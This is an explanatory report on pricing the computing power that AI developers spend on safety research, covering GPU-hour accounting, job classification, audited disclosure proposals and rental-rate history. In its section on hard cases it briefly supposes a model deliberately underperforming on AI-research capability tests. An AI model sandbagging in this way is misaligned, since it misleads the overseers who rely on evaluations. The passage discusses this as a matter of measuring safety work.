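# The opportunity cost of computing power given to AI safety research and testing

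## What a GPU-hour is and why it has more than one cost

Companies that develop large AI models run them on specialised processors, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units. They use some of these chips for safety work, which includes studying how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment research), attacking the model to find its failures before release (red-teaming), and monitoring what it does in use. An hour of chip time used for this work cannot also be used to answer customers or train a stronger model. The opportunity cost of the safety work is the value of what the developer gave up to do it. This cost does not appear on any invoice, and for the same chips in the same month it can be almost nothing or several million dollars, depending on what the developer would otherwise have used them for.

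### The unit

A GPU-hour is one AI chip held by a job for one hour, even if the job leaves the chip half idle. Cloud providers bill the same way. A customer who holds 8 chips for 3 hours pays for 24 GPU-hours, including any time the chips sit idle (Shimoni, *What is a GPU-hour?*, a vendor's glossary entry).

The amount of arithmetic done in a GPU-hour varies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula for the total: the chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that speed the job achieves (its utilisation), times the seconds it runs, times the number of chips. Two teams that each hold 1,000 chips for a month use the same number of GPU-hours, but a team running at 40% utilisation gets twice as much computation as one running at 20%. Hours held are the better measure of opportunity cost, because the developer loses the whole hour whatever the utilisation.

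Chips also differ in speed, so an hour on one type of chip is not equivalent to an hour on another. Mixed fleets are therefore commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) refers to a proposed unit for trading compute, the Standard Compute Unit, which equals one hour of an H100 at 16-bit precision, with preset factors for converting hours on other chips. These factors are approximate, since a newer chip may be three times as fast at one task and barely faster at another.

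### What a developer does with its chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single AI developer that divides its chips among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Computing used for safety is unavailable for the other two. Chips can also sit idle, which matters a good deal for the price.

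Research and training take a large share of an AI company's computing power, mostly for work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to those final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and unreleased models. A safety project that takes chips from research is therefore more likely to displace an experiment than to delay a major model's final training run.

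Serving customers is the use of computing that brings in money, and its share of the total varies between companies and from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI's 2025 computing split roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 in the prospectus for its share offering. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, $2.38 billion of this went to serving customers, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic didn't say how many chips these sums covered, so outsiders can't convert them to GPU-hours without further assumptions.

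People don't agree on what counts as safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing and evaluation. Much of this work uses the same kinds of jobs as capability research, such as training runs and experiments, so it is hard to identify from a list of jobs.

Logs from a university cluster give some idea of how much GPU time may go idle. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) recorded 724,120 GPU-hours on a Harvard cluster of about 2,000 GPUs between July 7 and August 1, 2026. That many GPUs could have supplied about 1.25 million GPU-hours over those 26 days, so jobs held them roughly 58% of the time. The other 42% includes repairs as well as idle time. Commercial developers have stronger reasons to keep their machines busy, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that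 they often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. They lose margin if they buy too much and customers if they buy too little. Anthropic has lately bought too little, and told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity.

### Opportunity cost, accounting cost and sunk cost

Opportunity cost is the value of the best use that the developer gave up. If a chip could have earned either $2 from a tenant or $6 from a customer in an hour, the opportunity cost of that hour is $6. The two amounts are not added together, because the chip could not have done both.

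The accounting cost of a GPU-hour is what the developer paid for it, which includes running costs and either a share of the chip's purchase price or, if the developer doesn't own the chip, the contract rent. Economists use the term sunk cost for money already spent that no present decision can recover. While a contract binds, future payments that the developer must make whether or not the chips run should affect a decision no more than sunk costs do.

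Such payments now make up a large part of what developers owe. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 30, 2027. It is less clear how much of the total is unavoidable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* recounts a Reuters report based on an earlier confidential prospectus, which gave a smaller total of $518 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that amount or would owe it regardless of use. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google a minimum regardless of use, but can leave its agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice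 once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. The SpaceXAI rent is therefore effectively sunk for a decision about December 2026 but avoidable for one about the following summer.

Under a fixed contract, a company pays the same bill whether or not it uses its chips for safety work. But safety work still has an opportunity cost if the company is turning customers away, because moving a chip from serving to testing gives up what those customers would have paid. Dividing the bill by the number of GPU-hours does not give this cost, because a rate that two companies agreed on two years ago may differ from what an hour could earn today.

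### Three prices for the same hour

The rental rate is the market price of one GPU-hour from a cloud provider, for a stated chip, contract length and date. It measures the cost of using a chip for safety work when the developer could have rented that chip to someone else, or can rent another to replace it. SpaceX, in a prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), describes training its own Grok 5 model in data centres where it also rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Rates on the same date can differ by contract length. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to two items, one of them $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said "costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments".

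Product revenue forgone is what customers would have paid for the work the chip could have done, less the costs that arise only with the sale, such as a reseller's commission. The chip's rent is not subtracted if the company owes it either way. The developer loses this revenue only if it has paying customers it cannot yet serve. If it already serves everyone who wants to pay, another GPU-hour spent serving customers brings in nothing, however profitable the average hour is.

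Lost research progress has no market price and is most naturally measured as delay. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research rises less than proportionally with the computing it receives. With his example exponent of one half, halving research's share of the chips cuts the pace to about 71% of its previous level. In his baseline scenario, research gets 50% of a fleet that doubles every six months, and the development period ends after 18 months. If safety work took five percentage points from research throughout, the pace at any given level of capability would fall by about 5%, and the period would end roughly 0.6 months later (calculated from his equations). These figures rest on assumptions about a future in which AI systems do much of the research, and nobody has measured the exponent for a real developer in that position. Converting the delay into dollars also requires an estimate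 of what a month's lead is worth.

In a textbook market, the three prices would be equal. A company that could freely rent chips in or out and shift them between jobs would do so until an extra hour was worth the same in every use, and that value would equal the rental rate. Anthropic does describe its computing as "a single, fungible pool" in its prospectus, which Gan quotes, but it buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Within any one quarter it can therefore add little, and only at the higher short-term rate. An extra GPU-hour may then be worth much more inside the company than the multi-year rate suggests. Economists use the term "shadow price" for this internal value, which is what one more GPU-hour would be worth to a company whose total capacity is fixed for the moment.

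### One thousand chips for thirty days

Suppose a safety team holds 1,000 chips for 30 days. It uses 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 GPU-hours. The prices below are illustrative and not from any particular date, and the totals are calculated from them.

| What the chips would otherwise have done | Assumed value of one GPU-hour | Opportunity cost of 720,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for an outside tenant | $2 | $1.44 million |
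| Served customers who were waiting | $6, net of the costs of the sale | $4.32 million |
| Stood idle | about $0.11 in running costs | about $80,000 |

The $2 figure is within the range of real offers. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists exactly that rate for a machine with one older Nvidia chip, and more than twice as much per chip for a newer type. The $6 figure is only an assumption.

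The 11 cents come from two Epoch AI estimates. *The finances of AI* puts the up-front costs of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 powered about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. That is about 917,000 per gigawatt, or 8 billion GPU-hours a year. Dividing $0.9 billion by those hours gives 11 cents. The extra cost of switching on an idle chip is lower, little more than the cost of the electricity, because staff and part of the cooling cost the same either way.

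Now suppose the developer has these chips under a contract that charges $3 per GPU-hour whether or not it uses them. It records a cost of $2.16 million for the month in all three cases. This is the correct accounting cost, but it matches none of the opportunity costs in the table.

A real month mixes busy and slack hours. If customers would have filled the chips for half the hours and nobody would have used them for the other half, the cost is about $2.2 million. A team that could run all its tests in the slack hours would pay almost nothing. This saving disappears if researchers have experiments queued for every free chip, because the slack hours then have value too.

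The example is small compared with the fleets of the leading developers. At Epoch AI's median estimate for December 2025, OpenAI's chips supplied 720,000 GPU-hours in about 25 minutes, and Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents did so in about 36 (arithmetic). Using one price throughout is reasonable for a quantity this small, but much less so for a tenth or a fifth of a fleet. A developer that released that many chips at once might not find enough customers at $6, or enough tenants at $2.

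### Who needs the figure, and which price answers the question

The right price for a GPU-hour depends on how far ahead a company is budgeting. This month, its capacity is fixed, so the relevant figure is the shadow price, which depends on the best other use for the chips, whether that is serving a paying customer or running an experiment. For next year's budget, the company can still contract for more capacity, so the multi-year rental rate comes closer to the cost of giving the safety team its own chips.

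Outsiders judging a promise such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing it had secured cannot see which customers or experiments are waiting to use the company's computers. The practical choice for them is the rental rate at the time, which anyone can check and which shows what the same computing would have cost on the market. It does not show how much the company would give up by keeping its promise. Estimating that means working out the revenue or progress forgone, which requires several assumptions about the company's business.

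Regulators face this question when they consider requiring tests. On July 23, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes independent evaluation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a study of what outside auditors require, cites the bill. The rental rate gives the direct cost of the chips for such tests. The rules for counting a model's development cost and computing also affect behaviour. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that laws increasingly attach duties to a model once its development cost or computing passes a threshold, and calls for accounting standards that do not discourage risk mitigation. If safety tests counted towards the threshold, a developer near it would have a reason to run fewer of them.

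A regulator also has to ask whose loss the price measures, because slower capability research is a loss to the company that does it but may be partly a gain for the public. In Gan's model, taking computing from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, though it also lengthens the exposure to danger at each level and makes customers wait for better models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes incentives to move resources from automated AI research to serving customers or safety work once that research passes a risk threshold. Such a policy is meant to reduce this research, so a regulator who counted the full private value of the lost research as a cost would be treating the policy's intended effect as a drawback.

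To estimate the cost, an analyst first decides which jobs count as safety work and adds up their GPU-hours, using H100-equivalents if the chips are mixed. The analyst then prices those hours, naming the use given up and stating the chip, contract and date behind the rate. The analyst can then apply that price to a research project, a test campaign or a company's promise. The final step is to repeat the calculation at other plausible prices to see whether the conclusion holds, and to subtract from the gross cost whatever the safety work returns to the company, such as a model that customers trust with more of their work.

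## Deciding which computing counts as safety work

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things outsiders can check now or will soon be able to check. Whether a particular job is safety work is harder to check, because safety and capabilities research look so alike.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a procedure for classifying computing jobs. They want AI companies to move chips away from capabilities research, and they propose regular, audited reports so that outsiders can check whether companies have done so. An analyst of safety costs could use the same records, but would have to classify some jobs differently.

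### From job logs to a disclosure

The company starts with a database that records every job and the GPU-hours it used. Dean and Larsen divide jobs into four kinds: research and development, running models for customers, running models inside the company, and monitoring. Each entry lists the user or account, the type of chip and the time window. A research entry also lists the code and datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents the job started. An entry for running a model lists the model, the amount of text it processed and the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the transcript. A monitoring entry links to the job being monitored.

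The links matter because a job's purpose is often unclear from its file names. One made-up entry in the proposal's diagram is a research job that uses a training script and a set of web data for 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. This is plainly capabilities work. Another entry lists an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. That job could be testing a model for dangerous skills or preparing practice tasks for the next model. If a later training run uses the same environments, the connection will appear in the log.

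The company then converts the hours on different chips into H100-equivalents and adds them up. The conversion ratios can change the safety share a good deal. Suppose safety researchers use 400,000 hours on H100s while everyone else uses 3 million hours on a newer chip. Safety research takes 11.8% of the raw GPU-hours, but its share falls to about 6% if one newer chip does the work of two H100s, and to about 4% if it does the work of three. Raw hours therefore make a safety team with older chips look better supplied than it is. Regulators face the same difficulty. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. The rule covers two generations of Nvidia chips above a limit of roughly 760 H100s, which equals about 380 newer chips at a ratio of two, or 250 at a ratio of three.

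Next, staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This covers experiments to improve algorithms, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and any internal use of models that supports these. They admit they have no crisp definition, but argue that the exact line matters little so long as a company can't make large capability gains with the computing classified as non-capabilities work. That may be good enough for enforcing a limit, but it is less suitable for estimating opportunity cost, because every hour of computing that is reclassified changes the total.

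The company also estimates how much of its capacity sat idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. A chip assigned to a job does not count as idle, even if the job uses it inefficiently.

The result is a short table of shares. Dean and Larsen give an example using an invented company. Their blog edition of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), also shows the same company after it has moved chips away from capabilities research.

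| Use of compute | Example disclosure | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output also used for training | 2% | 1% (implied by the total) |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 2% is customer work that the company later trains on, so the proposal adds it to the 64% for a capabilities total of 66%. Safety research falls under "other research", but that category covers any work with minimal capability benefits, so it could also include projects unrelated to safety. The company in the first column uses 4% of its computing for safety, or 8% if an analyst includes the classifiers, before considering mixed work.

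### Three rules for mixed work

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, predicts that most projects will combine safety and capabilities work and says a regulator probably couldn't separate the two.

A developer with about 30,000 H100-equivalents has roughly 10 million GPU-hours over two weeks. If it follows the example disclosure, it uses 6.8 million of those for research and development. Suppose 0.4 million of these are plainly safety research, 5.4 million plainly capabilities research, and 1 million mixed. The shares below are calculated from these assumed figures and leave out the safeguard classifiers.

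| How the analyst counts the mixed hours | Safety research, GPU-hours | Share of all compute | Share of research and development compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as capabilities | 0.4 million | 4% | 5.9% |
| Half as safety | 0.9 million | 9% | 13.2% |
| All as safety | 1.4 million | 14% | 20.6% |

The allocation of chips is the same in every row. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, not tied to any date, the two weeks of safety research cost $0.8 million in the top row and $2.8 million in the bottom one.

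Dean and Larsen count all mixed work as capabilities. This suits a limit on capabilities research, because a company can't escape the limit by giving an experiment a second purpose. It also gives a minimum estimate of what a company gives up for safety work. Counting all mixed work as safety gives a maximum, because it includes jobs that the company would have run anyway.

Splitting the hours between safety and other work comes closer to measuring opportunity cost, but the analyst needs a basis for the ratio. A sensible basis is what the company would have run without the safety aim. If a training run takes 100,000 GPU-hours and would have taken 80,000 without its safety component, the safety work used 20,000. The company can often work out the second figure from its own plans. Outsiders usually have to assume it and show how much the result depends on that assumption.

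Safety research can also advance capabilities. When the AI Futures Project modelled its policies, it assumed that a company using 25% of its computing power for safety research would advance capabilities as much as if it had given another 5% to capabilities research. On that assumption, five hours of computing for safety research produce the same capability gain as one hour for capabilities research. All 25% still counts as safety research, because none of it was available for other uses. The capability gain is a return on that computing, so its value is subtracted in the step from gross to net cost. An analyst who also counts a fifth of the hours as capabilities research deducts the same benefit twice.

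The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they run on their safety allocation, which would remove most of the need to decide what counts as safety work. A company that used the allocation for capabilities research would be using its own chips to produce results that its competitors could also use. The group suggests starting with a minimum of perhaps 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it later to perhaps 25%. But researchers may avoid using the company's best code in work that they must publish, and so study less relevant systems.

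### Hard cases

Training from human feedback is a common example of mixed work. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. They tend to prefer both useful answers and harmless ones, so the same GPU-hours make the model easier to sell and safer to use. A company with no interest in safety would still want a model that follows instructions, so counting the entire run as safety work would include a large part of ordinary product development. It makes sense to count only the additional hours spent on safety, such as those used to teach the model to refuse help with weapons.

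Interpretability work usually counts as safety research at first, because studying what happens inside a model need not make it more capable. Researchers may later find that the results help them train models faster. Under a rule that excludes any work with a capability benefit, the company would then have to reclassify the original computing jobs months after reporting them. An estimate of opportunity cost doesn't require this change, because the company gave up other uses of the chips when it ran the study, and the later discovery is part of what it got in return.

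Evaluations for dangerous capabilities look much like ordinary training in a log, because in both, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Dean and Larsen put evaluations under internal use of models, together with coding agents and the practice attempts that developers use in reinforcement learning. A test differs from training in how the developer uses the results. If the developer trains the next model on the scored attempts, the test has also contributed to capabilities work.

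Some safety tests involve training the model. A model might perform badly on purpose when its developer measures how well it can do AI research, and the AI Futures Project suggests exposing this by training the model further on AI research tasks. The training is meant to improve safety, but it may also make the model better at AI research. An analyst could reasonably count the training as safety work if the developer deletes the trained copy after the test, and as mixed work if the developer keeps using it.

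Misuse classifiers don't make a model more capable, so the rule for mixed work hardly affects them. Whether they count as safety work or as part of selling the product is less clear. In both versions of the example disclosure, they use about a fifth as much computing as serving customers does (their monitoring overhead), so they grow with sales. They account for half of the 14-percentage-point increase in classifiers and other research combined after the reallocation. A company might also run some of them without any concern for the public, because misuse can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Reporting classifier hours separately from research hours is clearer than giving one safety total.

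Companies and analysts may disagree about whether security counts as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, describes Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The commentator objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

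Adding up GPU-hours misses much of the cost of security, even when an analyst counts security as safety work. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its models better against theft. The delay would not appear in a log as a security job on the chips meant for training, because the company was free to use those chips for something else in the meantime. Any cost to Anthropic would come from lost time, which a count of safety GPU-hours leaves out.

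### A share of what?

The same amount of safety compute can be a small share of a company's total compute and a large share of its research compute. In Gan's scenario, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. That 5% is 9.1% of research compute. The gap between the two shares widens as customers use more of the total. In the reallocated example above, other research uses 11% of all compute and 37% of research and development compute.

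The safety hours an analyst counts must be part of the total they are divided by. Classifiers that monitor customers' requests are part of serving those customers, so their hours don't belong in a share of research and development compute. If an analyst adds them to the safety hours but still divides by research and development compute alone, the share in the first example doubles from 5.9% to 11.8%.

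A share of spending can also differ from a share of computing. The Anthropic accounts mentioned earlier imply that about 73% of compute expenses went to uses other than serving customers. The share of GPU-hours would be the same only if a dollar bought the same amount of computing in every use. The two shares will differ if a company rents expensive short-term capacity for one purpose and uses older contracts for another.

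A company can also promise a percentage of the computing it holds on a particular date, as OpenAI did in 2023. This fixes the amount of computing, so its share of the fleet shrinks as the fleet grows. In Gan's scenario, the developer's fleet doubles every six months. If the developer set aside 5% of its initial fleet for safety research and never added more, that share would fall to 2.5% after six months and about 0.6% after 18. If it kept the share at 5%, the amount of computing for safety research would double every six months.

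Readers therefore need to know the total and the date behind a published percentage before they can convert it into GPU-hours. This applies to the 6% and 12% that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. They also need to know whether the total includes idle capacity. In the example disclosure, 7% of capacity is idle, so other research is 4% of all capacity and 4.3% of the capacity in use. That difference is small, but it would be large for a company with many new racks not yet running.

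### How a count goes wrong

The simplest way for a company to inflate its safety share is to relabel capabilities jobs as safety work. As a partial defence, Dean and Larsen propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing hours in the category really went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, it would include one about 45% of the time. These percentages are calculated on the assumption that the category contains many projects. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from a description written by the company.

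A company can also keep work out of its own records by paying another firm to generate training data, or to run a model through practice tasks and send back the scored results. The work runs on the other firm's chips, so the hours don't appear in the company's log. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It would rely on whistleblowers and on auditors with wide internal access to check that they comply. Purchase records would also help, because the company still has to pay the outside firm.

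Safety work done outside the company can also be undercounted. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a developer could meet its safety minimum by donating computing to safety nonprofits. The developer gives up the use of those chips just as it would for its own research, but its project log may not show what the nonprofit did with them. If outside testers reach a model through an ordinary customer account, their safety tests appear as customer use. An analyst can correct for both by asking for a list of donations and testing contracts.

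A change of definition is harder to notice because the company may have good reasons for it. In the example with mixed work, counting half of that work as safety instead of counting it all as capabilities raises the safety share of all compute from 4% to 9%, even with no new experiments. A company could show the effect by publishing the previous period's figure under both definitions. It could do the same when it changes its chip-conversion ratios, which Dean and Larsen want in every report. Casper and colleagues' seven principles for counting development costs are also meant to make gaming harder and to have companies apply the rules consistently.

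Dean and Larsen point out that once a company has a target to meet, people can gradually start labelling computing generously as safety work and turning to outside suppliers, without intending to deceive anyone. They propose that the company state explicitly that it has done neither, and publish the report where a false statement carries a penalty, starting with the safety framework it files under California's SB 53.

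### What an auditor can check

According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an auditor has to confirm both that the computing they can see matches the claimed split and that the company has no other computing.

An auditor looking for hidden computing can start by checking that a company's recorded jobs and idle time add up to the total GPU-hours available, which is 10.08 million over two weeks for a company with 30,000 chips. A shortfall suggests missing entries. The check depends on a complete inventory of chips, so the auditor also needs purchase records and rental contracts. Reported idle time needs a separate check, because the 7% in the example disclosure is larger than the 4% for other research and could conceal a substantial project. Electricity records would help, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

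Technical tools can only partly help an auditor decide which computing counts as safety work. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes checks that would establish whether chips only run approved models and do no training, such as rerunning a random sample of the work and comparing the results. These checks would not distinguish safety evaluations from coding agents or practice attempts for reinforcement learning, because all three consist of running a model. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for policing an international agreement are not ready to use. But an auditor with access to a company's staff and code has an easier task than a rival government would, and can ask people why they ran a job.

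Dean and Larsen argue that a determined company could get around their basic procedure, but that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. That figure is a projection for a proposed system, based on their own analysis of possible attacks and countermeasures, not an error rate from a working audit. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

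ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, considers whether restricting American companies' computing would make the United States lose its lead, and concludes that it probably would not. Because it examines only the effects of such limits, support for the accuracy of the accounting still comes largely from the proposal's own argument.

If the 6% error means six percentage points of all compute, it is tolerable for the intended purpose, because an auditor could still easily tell a company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities from one that uses 20%. But the same error would be too large for measuring a small safety budget. A company that reports using 4% of its compute for non-capabilities research might really be using anything from none to 10%, and any dollar figure based on that share would be just as uncertain.

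## Pricing safety compute at market rental rates

Once an analyst has counted the GPU-hours that went to safety work, the simplest way to price them is to ask what the same chips would have rented for:

cost = number of chips × hours held × rental rate

Completed H100 rentals were priced at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026. At that rate, the safety team in the earlier example, which holds 1,000 chips for 30 days, uses $1.97 million of computing power (720,000 GPU-hours, calculated).

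If the company's log records only the time when the chips were running jobs, the analyst should add the time when they were reserved but idle. Suppose the team reserved all 1,000 chips for the month but ran jobs for 60% of it. The log contains 432,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.18 million at the same rate. Because no one else could use the chips during the reservation, the analyst should divide the logged hours by 0.6 to get the full 720,000. If the company let other teams use the chips in the gaps, the logged hours need no correction.

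### Choosing a rate

The hourly rental rate is harder to determine than the number of GPU-hours. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a blog post from the GPU rental company Spheron, gives a range of $2.20 to $12.29 an hour for the same H100 in July 2026.

An analyst pricing safety compute must first specify the type of chip. Nvidia's main recent data-centre chips are the A100, released in 2020, the H100, and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news item, cites figures from the market-data firm Silicon Data showing that a B200 rented for about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August 2026, while an H100 cost nearly $3. If the analyst has already converted the hours into H100-equivalents, the price must be converted too. If a B200 does the work of two H100s, the midpoint price of $5.65 is about $2.83 per H100-equivalent, and multiplying H100-equivalent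 hours by $5.65 would double the estimated cost.

Contract length can affect the price as much as the type of chip. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, shows that the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, while the firm's composite index stood at $6.62. The index combines posted prices with survey data and gives the largest clouds the most weight. The contract used for pricing should cover the time the chips would otherwise have been free. That means a one- to three-year contract for a safety team with its own permanent chips, and a short-term price for a two-week test campaign, even if the company holds the chips on a long lease.

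Large training runs need thousands of chips on a fast network, and such clusters cost more per chip than single machines. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) gives three rates for an H100 in April 2026, depending on the network, host machine and support included: $2.69, $3.59 and $6.52. A developer that runs a safety test on part of a training cluster gives up the use of that part for training, so the higher rate applies even if the test is simple and might have run on the cheapest grade.

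Posted prices at the largest clouds are higher still. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists a machine with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour on Amazon's cloud and $88.49 on Google's, or $6.88 and $11.06 per chip. A developer that rents tens of thousands of chips negotiates its own price, so posted prices are better used as upper limits than as estimates.

The rental rate should be from the month when the team used the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, so the same project would have cost 38% more five months later.

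How much less a very large buyer pays is mostly guesswork, but a rough estimate is possible for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, and cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it supplied about 7.9 billion H100-equivalent hours that year, at an average of $2.03 each (calculated). One-year H100 contracts cost between $1.45 and $2.10 an hour in 2025, and the composite index ranged from $2.79 to $3.60. OpenAI therefore seems to have paid roughly the contract price for each H100-equivalent hour, without a large discount.

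A large buyer in a hurry may pay extra. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX costs up to $15 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, it covers Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the maximum price would be $5.71 per GPU-hour. Anthropic would need about another 325,000 H100-equivalents from Colossus 2 to bring the average down to $2.74 (both calculated). Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

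### Rental rates from 2023 to 2026

Most publishers of GPU prices have a stake in the market. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, but it also helps AI companies find chips to rent and sells its detailed data. It therefore sees real deals but stands to gain when customers worry about a shortage. Silicon Data is a market data business. Some of its earlier figures come from Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025), a post on an infrastructure vendor's blog. CCIR is a little-known publisher that draws its rates from 25 operators. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), from the software company IntuitionLabs, collects list prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) is a short news report that doesn't name the firms behind its two measures.

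All prices in the table are in dollars per GPU-hour. The one-year contract ranges and the composite index are from SemiAnalysis.

| Period | H100, one-year contract | H100, other measures | A100 and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62, composite | – |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $2.15–2.45 | $4.44, composite; $3.06, Silicon Data (September) | – |
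| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34, composite; $2.36, Silicon Data (June) | – |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84, composite | – |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82, composite; just under $2, Silicon Data | B200: just under $5, Silicon Data |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80, composite | – |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.69, $3.59 and $6.52 by grade, CCIR | A100: $1.07 and $2.33; B200: $3.77, $6.59 and $8.60; CCIR |
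| August 2026 | – | nearly $3, Silicon Data | B200: $5.50–5.80, Silicon Data |
| October 2026 | – | $2.74, completed rentals, and $3.53, advertised median, EconoTimes; $5.97, prepaid blocks on Amazon's cloud, IntuitionLabs | – |

The H100 was scarce in 2023, but its price fell over the next two years as supply caught up. The midpoint of the one-year range dropped 43%, from $2.98 in the second half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Crosley counts more than 300 providers in the market by the end of that period. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025. Crosley's headline figure is a 64% drop, but it starts from a peak price of $8 an hour. The Silicon Data index in the same post fell 23% between September 2024 and June 2025.

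H100 prices rose, according to SemiAnalysis, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling once Blackwell chips arrived, because the newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Demand for running openly available models held prices up in late 2025, and coding agents and image and video generation added to that demand in the new year. A sharp rise in memory prices in January 2026 then led server makers to charge more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. AI companies also renewed their leases on old H100 clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

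The composite index shows almost none of this. It stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March 2026, while the midpoint of the one-year range rose from about $1.78 to $2.35. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their posted on-demand prices and instead sell out when demand rises. By February, no on-demand H100s were available. An analyst who relied on posted prices would therefore have missed the shortage.

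Measures of Blackwell prices disagree more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that a16z, an investor in AI companies, used Ornn Data figures to say that B200 rents had risen 120% since January and H100 rents 35%. Silicon Data's B200 figures rose only about 10% to 20% between January and August. A 120% rise from just under $5 would have brought the price to nearly $11, so Ornn probably started from a much lower figure. The blogger and investor Tunguz describes a glut in November 2025 that left B200s only $0.28 an hour more expensive than H200s, an improved version of the H100. The gap later widened to $1.80.

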